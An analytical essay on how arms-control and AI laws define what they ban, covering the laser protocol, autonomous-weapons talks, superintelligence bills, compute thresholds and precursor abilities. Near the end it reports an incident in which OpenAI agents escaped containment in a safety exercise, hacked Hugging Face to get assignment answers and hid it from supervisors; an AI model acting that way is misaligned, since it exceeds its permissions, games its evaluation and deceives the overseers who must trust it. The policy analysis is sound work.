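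Another reader could reasonably change a third of these scores. Even if they were all correct, they would prove very little, because five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases are also not a fair sample. Governments sign bans mainly on things they are willing to give up, so a list of signed bans will make low value look important. The list also leaves out proposals that never became treaties, like the Soviet draft of 1975.

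The explanations are also hard to separate. Blinding lasers had little military value as a category only because the American definition left out the lasers that armies valued. A ban on every laser that could blind would have failed because it covered those too. So good drafting created the low value that seems to explain the ban's success. A definition's most important function is probably to mark off a technology that governments are willing to give up, and then to give everyone else grounds to object when someone breaks the ban. No definition in these cases restrained a government that wanted the weapon and thought it could get away with it.

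### Whether failed rules leave something behind

Some scholars think that sorting bans into successes and failures overlooks their influence on later law. In their view, states almost always borrow principles and analogies from earlier rules when they write weapons law, so an early rule can be useful long after armies have ignored it or made it obsolete.

The example of bullets is persuasive because there is evidence at every step that somebody used the earlier rule. The preamble of the 1868 declaration condemned weapons that needlessly aggravate suffering. Delegates in 1899 used that idea against expanding bullets. American military lawyers still have to review each new bullet for superfluous injury before the forces can adopt it.

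Bombing is a weaker example. The balloon declaration lapsed, but in 1907 states amended the rules of land warfare to forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", to cover attacks from the air. In 1923 jurists drafted rules for air warfare, including a ban on bombing to terrorize civilians, but no government adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether, and some delegates objected that anyone could convert civil aircraft into bombers. States did not adopt binding treaty rules until 1977. By then the Second World War had destroyed dozens of cities, and that destruction may have contributed more to the 1977 rules than the balloon declaration did.

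The argument depends on having another chance to write the rule. A failed rule on bullets leaves lessons for the people who write the next one, but those lessons are less useful if the first failure is irreversible.

### The laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that the laser protocol had separated an unacceptable laser from useful ones before armies had widely deployed it, and that negotiators could do the same for autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, replied the same year that the protocol was a poor precedent because few of the conditions that had helped earlier bans were present. A blinding laser is one device with one unpleasant effect, whereas autonomy is a capacity that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Armies want it because machines react faster than people and keep working when an enemy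 jams the radio link. By her definition, several armies already had autonomous weapons, so a preemptive ban was impossible.

Hardly any of the five conditions in the table favours a ban on these weapons. Many states can build them, their military value is high, and people disagree about whether being killed by a machine's decision is worse than being killed by a frightened conscript's. Compliance would be very hard to check, because the same drone can be programmed to wait for an operator's approval or not, and its wreckage may not show which. Diplomats could still work on the wording, and they spent much of the next decade doing so.

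### Twelve years on a characterization

Informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the laser protocol. The parties set up a formal expert group in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In October 2025, Liu listed the definition as still among the main disagreements and thought the group might well not reach consensus (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

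The diplomats called their text a "characterization" rather than a "definition", which committed them to less. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a weapon integrated with other technology so that it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening during those steps. A system still fits the description if an operator sets the parameters of the target, or if it can be used without killing anyone. A further clause leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

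The final wording kept the emphasis on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record on 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its report, that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. He said the description does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but had not adopted them.

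So the negotiators, with good reason, rejected the method of the treaty that campaigners had offered them as a model. A maker could truthfully say that it had designed a drone for supervised use, even if changing one setting let the drone choose its own targets. A capability test would cover that drone because it has the setting.

That test covers many weapons. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, fits because it can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without anyone touching a trigger. A munition that circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects also fits, since its operators choose only a class of target. Under the chair's understandings, a system is choosing the target if the people planning the attack specify only a category, but not if they have picked out a particular formation themselves. Drones in Ukraine that a pilot points at a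 vehicle and that software then steers through jamming would therefore seem to fall outside the test.

Governments could accept such a broad description because the December draft attaches few new obligations to it. The draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used lawfully, and existing law already prohibits using any such weapon. Its most substantial addition is to require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", through measures such as limiting an operation's area, duration and types of target. The laser protocol instead defined the weapons narrowly and banned them outright.

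On 4 September, Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterization was merely descriptive and the text created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Austria wanted it to be such a step. At a later preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

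### What the November 2026 conference decided

The parties to the parent treaty had an agreed description of the weapon for the first time when they met in Geneva for their review conference, but on 21 November they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

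The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block a stronger outcome. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was adequate. Israel was also opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The article quoted a diplomat from the other side, who called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

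The talks on autonomous weapons are about as close to an experiment as the subject offers. After years of disagreeing about what an autonomous weapon was, governments settled on a description in September. In November the same governments blocked a treaty on other grounds, so agreed wording was clearly not enough to secure one. It is harder to say whether the lack of agreed wording had been a real obstacle, because the September text had no legal consequences. If a ban had depended on it, the American and Russian delegations would probably have argued over each word, much as the British and Americans did over rangefinders in 1995.

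In 1995, the United States dropped its objection to a laser protocol when nobody had yet issued blinding lasers to troops in quantity. By 2026, the reluctant governments were those that have the technology (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026), and countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Whatever the group produces in 2028 will therefore not be a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons as a class, though it could still preemptively ban particular kinds, such as systems designed to hunt people.

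The 98 governments could write their own treaty in another forum. Sympathetic states did this when campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions also ran into the consensus rule, and their treaties opened for signature in 1997 and 2008. Russia has already argued that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. The parties could make such a treaty as strict as they liked, but the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out of it, as they have stayed out of the other two.

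## How superintelligence is defined in bills, statements and draft treaties

Between September 2025 and September 2026, American legislators, campaigners and researchers wrote at least five definitions of superintelligence, which nobody has built. Diplomats in Geneva, by contrast, needed twelve years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, some of which armies already had.

Some definitions of superintelligence are capability definitions, which compare an AI system's mental abilities with those of people. Others are outcome definitions, which cover a system that could destroy humanity or take power away from it. An outcome definition still describes an ability, because it applies to a system that could cause the disaster, whether or not it ever does. A state crosses ENMOD's threshold, by contrast, only when the damage happens.

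### From a philosophy book to the Senate

The best-known capability definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he tentatively applied the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He excluded chess programs because they are clever only at chess. Bostrom wrote the definition for a philosophical argument, not for inspectors to apply, and it does not specify which domains are "of interest".

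The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The call is a single sentence that gives conditions for lifting the ban but does not define superintelligence. Just before it, a passage about what AI companies hope to build describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Statement also praises the benefits that AI tools may bring, so its organizers evidently wanted the ban to cover only systems far more capable than the products people already use. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted the call in a draft bill to halt the building of AI data centres.

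*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence by outcome. The definition covers any AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to recognize such a system, because the draft's working rules mostly limit the computation used in training.

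Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to the text on congress.wiki, its purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base regulation. It would not ban superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial summary, describes the systems that the testing programme must look out for as ones that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. The conditions about autonomy and self-modification would exclude a system that only answers questions, however capable it is. Congress Docket, another unofficial summary, gives the second condition as "superhuman cognitive performance", which would exclude a system that only matches human ability, while Legisletter's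 wording would include it if it met the other conditions.

### The Sanders bill in September

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. The Act contains a capability definition and an outcome definition, and a system that meets either one would be illegal.

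*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released on the day of the announcement, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that people could easily modify to reach that level. A separate part of the definition, based on outcomes, covered systems able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

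*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and also lists systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

OpenAI released a new model, Astra, that day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People generally use that term for AI that equals human reasoning, and treat superintelligence as a stage beyond it. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording about matching human intelligence would have banned Astra, while the wording about surpassing human intelligence would not.

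Press accounts of the text introduced on 23 September describe a higher threshold. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a system must beat human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks". *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the software blogger Ganglani's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) also used "exceeds".

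A journalist shortening a definition could easily drop the words "match or". It is less likely that four writers would all do so, though they may have influenced one another. Stan's "most" also differs from "a broad range". The sponsors therefore seem to have made the definition stricter twice in 20 days, so that a system must now outperform people, not just match them, and must do so in most domains instead of a broad range.

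The part of the definition about outcomes seems to have changed too. Stan and the Associated Press both describe it as the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and neither mentions the US government. The earlier example was odd, because a system could undermine one government with forged news stories and still leave humanity in charge of its own affairs.

The sponsors want companies that break the ban to face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as a court order dissolving the business. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compared with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Anyone who tried to get around the ban would also be liable. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian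 magazine Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Ganglani contrasts these penalties with the European Union's AI Act, whose heaviest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If a model were found to fit the definition, the company could therefore be shut down, its staff imprisoned and the model destroyed. Because the consequences are so severe, American courts would expect the definition to give fair warning of what is banned, as the vagueness doctrine requires.

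### Britain and the president

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 8 September that a bill in Britain also sought a ban. If two countries defined superintelligence differently, a company could lawfully finish a model in one country that officials would have to destroy in the other.

President Trump uses the word far more loosely. Roll Call reported that he told the UN General Assembly in September he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

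A definition in an American statute would override his usage in court, but a joint declaration by two governments might not define the term. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping, China's president, who was visiting Washington that week, on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. If the two presidents had promised to restrain "superintelligence" without defining it, the promise could have covered every chatbot or no existing system.

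### One model, several verdicts

The definitions based on capability differ in how far a system must surpass people, in how many domains, and which people it must surpass. For example, experts might test a model on 20 kinds of mental work, from tax law to reading X-rays, and find that it at least matches a competent professional on 16, beats that professional on 12 of those, and beats the best living specialist on three.

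Under the summary of 3 September, the model is superintelligent, because 16 of 20 domains is a broad range. Under the text that Stan describes, the answer depends on who counts as "human", because the model outperforms a competent professional in 12 domains, which is most of them, but the best specialist in only three. Under the Statement's wording, the model is far from superintelligent, because it would have to outperform every specialist by a wide margin in nearly all 20.

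How the testers divide up the domains can also change the result. Suppose the model trails the professional in medicine, and the testers replace that domain with eight medical specialties in which it also trails. The same model now leads in 12 of 27 domains, fewer than half, instead of 12 of 20.

Real models are uneven in a similar way. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was proved with AI. A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof for that paper, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

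In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a remarkable rate for research.

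AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Some came fairly close. Graders gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% against that standard, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data centre.

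*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), by a team at Google, collects 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question. Nearly three quarters of the errors were failures of visual perception.

The table applies each definition to the strongest models of November 2026, taken as a group.

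| Definition | Lead over people | Breadth | Outcome | Does it cover the strongest models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Greatly exceeds" | Virtually all domains of interest | None | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025, as Legisletter gives it | Match or exceed | Most domains | None, but requires autonomy and potential self-modification | Arguable |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "Significantly outperform all humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None | No |
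| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Enough to cause the outcome | Not stated | Could destroy humanity | Probably not, but no test could confirm it |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | "Match or exceed" | A broad range | Or could disempower humanity | Probably yes |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 23 September 2026, as Stan gives it | Exceed | Most domains or tasks | Or could destroy or disempower humanity | Arguable |

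The "no" verdicts are well supported, because Epoch's own staff outperformed the models at Epoch's work. The "probably yes" is also fairly well supported, because mathematics, programming and written examinations already amount to a broad range, and the definition it applies to does not require a system to be good at everything.

The middle verdicts depend on questions that the drafters have not answered. Today's best models would probably beat a randomly chosen adult on most written tasks. They would lose to the best person in each field on most of them, although on the two assumptions that Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted, a model outdid every computer scientist who had tried. "All humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and a company of engineers can design an airliner that no single engineer could.

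A court would also have to decide how to run the comparison. The definitions do not specify how many tries a system gets or how much help it may have. *Humanity's First Exam* scores the same models at 98% or 86%, depending on whether one correct answer in several tries is enough. The summary's clause about easy modification is necessary because a developer could otherwise hide an ability behind safety training that someone else could quickly undo. But the summary gives no measure of "easily", and a model that fails alone may succeed once an engineer connects it to a search engine or has twenty copies check one another's work.

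### Could it destroy humanity?

Defining superintelligence by its outcomes avoids the arguments about averages and domains. Such a definition would cover a system that fails the strictest capability tests because it cannot read a clock face, but is still dangerous because it can break into any computer and manipulate the people who run it. The definition also ties the ban to a harm that everyone understands, as the campaign against blinding lasers did.

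Nobody can run the test. Evaluators can measure parts of the ability, such as hacking, persuasion or knowledge of pathogens, but experts disagree about which combination would be enough. The answer also depends on conditions outside the model. A system might be able to start a lethal pandemic while companies sell synthetic DNA without checking their customers, but not once they start checking, so it could become illegal, or legal again, without anyone altering it.

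Ganglani thinks this part of the definition covers too much. He describes it as applying to any system capable of causing extinction or catastrophic destruction, and argues that a narrow model that could design a pathogen might qualify. That follows from his paraphrase, but the Associated Press version requires a system able to plan and execute the destruction. A design tool does neither on its own, because a person would have to choose the target and make the pathogen. The concern is more serious for a tool connected to an automated laboratory.

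The outcome limb may also cover too little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which people gradually lose influence as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI. No single system would have planned or executed that loss, so the limb would not apply.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of the Act disagree about what it would do to current products. Ganglani writes that no AI today meets the definition, so the bill would not ban any existing product. Reason argues that it would outlaw systems already in use. Both could be right, because Ganglani is discussing the definition of superintelligence, while Reason relies on the Act's separate list of precursor characteristics. As evidence, Ganglani correctly notes that the best models still fail tasks a competent intern can handle, but a model can fail at many tasks and still exceed people at most of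 them.

Reason also objects that the Act would punish developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Every ban on possessing a weapon works that way. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids a stock of weaponized anthrax that has never hurt anyone. But people know what anthrax does, while a jury deciding whether a model could disempower humanity would have only forecasts to go on, and the accused might face 20 years in prison.

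Supporters have mostly defended the ban without discussing its wording. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to ABC News. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the technology might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he hoped the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but thought a more measured approach was necessary.

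Ganglani himself gives the best argument for a low bar when he warns that a line drawn too narrowly "catches nothing until it is too late". If officials had to wait until a system beat all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, they would be trying to shut down something better than they are at law, hacking and persuasion. A low bar gives them more time, but the one in the summary of 3 September probably covers models that people use every day.

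The Statement's high threshold is easier to defend than the same threshold would be in a criminal law, because its organizers were collecting signatures. People who use AI at work and fear its successors could sign without agreeing on exactly where to draw the line between the two. A legislature that copied the description into a statute would have to draw that line, and could find that the ban took effect too late to enforce.

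Sanders and Casar's bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, and it lapses in early January 2027, when a new Congress takes over. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said a priority for the new Congress should be a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a ban might not need to compare machines with people. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

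## Banning measurable warning signs: computing power and precursor abilities

Engineers cannot tell halfway through a training run whether the finished model will outthink every human specialist, but the company knows how much computation it has used because it planned and paid for it. Drafters therefore often base their working rules on a proxy that is easy to measure and tends to rise with the danger. Older treaties used the 400-gram limit on exploding bullets and the 20/200 line on the eye chart in this way.

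For AI, the usual stand-in is the computation used in training, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and training the largest models takes more than 10^25 of them, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Some drafts would also ban precursor characteristics, which are abilities that could lead to superintelligence and that evaluators might detect earlier.

### What nuclear inspectors count

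Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly track nuclear material rather than bombs. Their basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is in a form ready for use, inspectors aim to detect within about a month that a significant quantity is missing. This works because a nuclear weapon requires such material, producing the material takes large, conspicuous plants, and instruments can measure it.

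Inspectors use these quantities mainly to decide what to watch, much as they use the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The quantities do not define what the law forbids. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans most of its parties from making or acquiring nuclear weapons but never defines "nuclear weapon". Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, enough by the agency's measure for thousands of bombs, without breaking any rule.

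Even these numbers are outdated. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued that modern designs could work with much less. The agency has kept its figure at 8 kilograms.

### A lawyer's case for precursors

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in September 2025, holds up the nuclear rules as a model. It argues that a ban on whatever might cause human extinction cannot take effect until the extinction has happened. Ordinary law can tolerate vague wording because society survives a wrong verdict, but companies employ lawyers to find the edge of every rule. The post gives the example of multinationals that avoid perhaps 80% of what a tax law was meant to collect. An AI ban that companies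 could avoid to that extent would be useless.

The lawyer proposes naming the abilities that make a catastrophe possible, setting a precise threshold for each, and holding developers liable whatever they intended. The lawyer suggests, only as examples, an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, and deceive people systematically. If safety researchers don't do this work, the lawyer expects policymakers to fall back on limits on computation, which company lawyers would then work around.

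The post's opening step is too strong, because a court could in principle apply an outcome definition before any disaster, though proving what a system can do would be hard. The nuclear comparison is also looser than the post implies. The 8 and 25 kilogram figures are inspection targets, and another of the post's examples, missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, comes from voluntary export guidelines. But the practical conclusion still holds, because inspectors need something they can measure.

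In the comments, one reader doubted that most proposals define the danger by outcome, pointing to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes forbidding people to own more than eight of the best AI chips. The lawyer conceded that the claim was too broad and that a chip limit, though imperfect, was at least workable.

Another commenter compared precursor lists with the 1994 American ban on assault weapons. That law identified guns by model and by features, some of which made a rifle look military without making it deadlier, while powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter wanted the American and Chinese governments to publish a list of forbidden steps, with a catch-all clause forbidding any other route to superintelligence. The lawyer replied that company counsel would look for loopholes in whatever the text said.

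A lawyer working in Tokyo disagreed that vague rules always favour companies. By the lawyer's account, Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its rules vague, publishes answers to companies' questions, and punishes anyone who exploits those answers in bad faith. The system relies on a professional agency that everybody has to deal with, but a multinational AI company could train its model in another country, as the original poster pointed out.

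### Five limits on computation

| Rule | Status | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | The developer must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposed, 2025 | 10^26 | Federal testing is compulsory, and nobody may deploy the system without complying |
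| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed, 2026 | 10^25 | Development stops until a new department has staff and rules |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Proposed, 2025 | 10^24 | Training is prohibited; runs between 10^22 and 10^24 go ahead under monitoring |

In the two laws already in force, the computing limit only determines which developers have extra duties. Under the European law, a model above the limit is presumed to pose "systemic" risk, but its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model that does. The Commission can also change the limit. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If either limit is set badly, some companies file unnecessary reports and others that should file do not.

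The proposed bills attach more consequences to the computing-power threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its testing programme, according to Legisletter, and the fine for ignoring the programme would be at least $1,000,000 a day, according to congress.wiki. The Sanders-Casar bill would immediately stop work on systems at or above 10^25, Stan reported, and after the pause would require a federal charter for any company building or selling such systems. Under these bills, a misplaced threshold would stop lawful research or let dangerous research continue.

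The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to the nuclear model, with AI chips in place of plutonium. Governments would track the chips and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor, to keep them in monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a secret cluster just under the chip limit could train a small model with 10^22 operations in about a week. Reaching the prohibited level of 10^24 operations would take about two years, which is too long to be useful.

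The draft would let a technical body revise its numbers as methods improve, so the parties would not need to negotiate a new treaty each time. The parties would also ban research that makes training more efficient or harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues still concede that new methods of development could weaken the agreement. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the scheme, because much of ordinary computer science is finding ways to do the same calculation with less work.

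### How a fixed limit ages

Suppose Congress sets a limit of 10^25 operations and never revisits it, while better algorithms halve the computation needed for any given ability every year. After four years, the same ability takes a sixteenth as much computation, so a developer who stays at the limit can build what would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations when Congress voted.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the requirement halves faster than that, about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, the requirement would halve six times in four years, a factor of 64, so the limit would permit the equivalent of 6.4 × 10^26. At fourteen months it would permit about 1.1 × 10^26, and at five months nearly 8 × 10^27. To keep forbidding the same abilities at the eight-month rate, Congress would have to lower the limit to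 about 1.6 × 10^23 by the fourth year.

The estimate covers progress only up to 2023. If AI has since doubled the speed at which researchers find better algorithms, the requirement would halve every four months, and the limit would permit the equivalent of 4 × 10^28 after four years. That is an extreme case, but it shows how much the effect of a computation limit depends on the first ability in the Sanders-Casar list of precursors.

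Actual models show the same trend. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which beat the original 2023 GPT-4 on most standard tests. By outside estimates, DeepSeek used about a sixth of the computation used for GPT-4. GPT-4 was above the European limit, and V3 was well below it.

As chips get cheaper, more companies can also afford to train models above a fixed limit. The limit gradually covers developers whose models no longer stand out, while permitting stronger models beneath it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by the middle of 2025. Legislators could lower the limit on a schedule, but the schedule would depend on an accurate forecast, and it would outlaw training runs that had been legal a year earlier.

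### Distillation and computation spent after training

Distillation, a common technique in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, weakens the link between training computation and ability even when algorithms don't improve. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model in a country without a limit, has it write out millions of worked solutions, and then uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on them at home. The small model gains much of the large one's skill, though usually not all of it. If the home country set its limit at the Sanders-Casar figure of 10^25 FLOP and counted only the small model's own training, the small model would be legal at a tenth of the limit.

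The European law requires developers to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which includes writing the solutions. It does not clearly require them to count the computation used to train the model that wrote them. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a very large one, but only if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million.

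The other technique is to use the computation after training, when the model runs. Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and a model given an hour can solve problems that it fails when given a minute. Running a finished model is not training, so it does not count towards any of the five limits, and neither does connecting the model to better tools. The extra training that teaches a model to reason does count, but it can be cheap. One of the commenters on the lawyer's post recalled that within about four months of OpenAI's release, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000.

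Plutonium is different, because a bomb-maker cannot make up for missing plutonium by letting the bomb run for longer. Tracking chips partly solves the problem, because a company needs chips both to train models and to run them. But an inspector who sees a busy data centre would have to find out whether it was training a model or running one.

### The Act's list of precursors

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies on precursor abilities as well as computation. According to Reason, it defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one, including inside a company's own offices. Stan reported that the sponsors'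 summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

Hacking is the easier of these two traits to test, since evaluators can give a model a protected computer and see whether it gets in. The phrase "could lead to" is much looser, since better memory or faster chips could lead to superintelligence. A court would probably limit the phrase to the six named examples, if only to keep it from being void for vagueness.

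The charge that the bill would outlaw today's products is based on this list. In the Reason article, Del Schlangen cited the sponsors' own announcement of the bill, in which they said that existing models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If the sponsors were right, the bill would make it illegal for companies to keep products that people use every day.

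The sponsors can reply that existing models are dangerous and that the bill is meant to reach them. Axios reported that Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to conceal it and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A ban on hacking abilities would have covered that behaviour, whereas a computation limit would not have. Sanders and Casar also envisaged that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model and keep it. But as Schlangen describes the introduced text, possessing the unrepaired model would already be an offence.

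His reading also depends on what "automating" research means. AI writes most of the code at leading labs, so it has automated part of the work. If the word means carrying out the whole process, from choosing a question to judging the result, the best models of 2026 fall short. An American court applying the rule of lenity would probably choose this narrower meaning. "Greatly accelerate" would then matter more, and there is now some evidence of how large the acceleration is.

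### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a small team examine Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, along with staffing and computing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

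On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times its old level. But the overall estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The Act gives no number for "greatly", so it is unclear whether any of these increases would count.

A numerical threshold would not have settled the argument either. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic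 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The company and its evaluators had largely the same data, yet could not be sure which side of a threshold the models were on.

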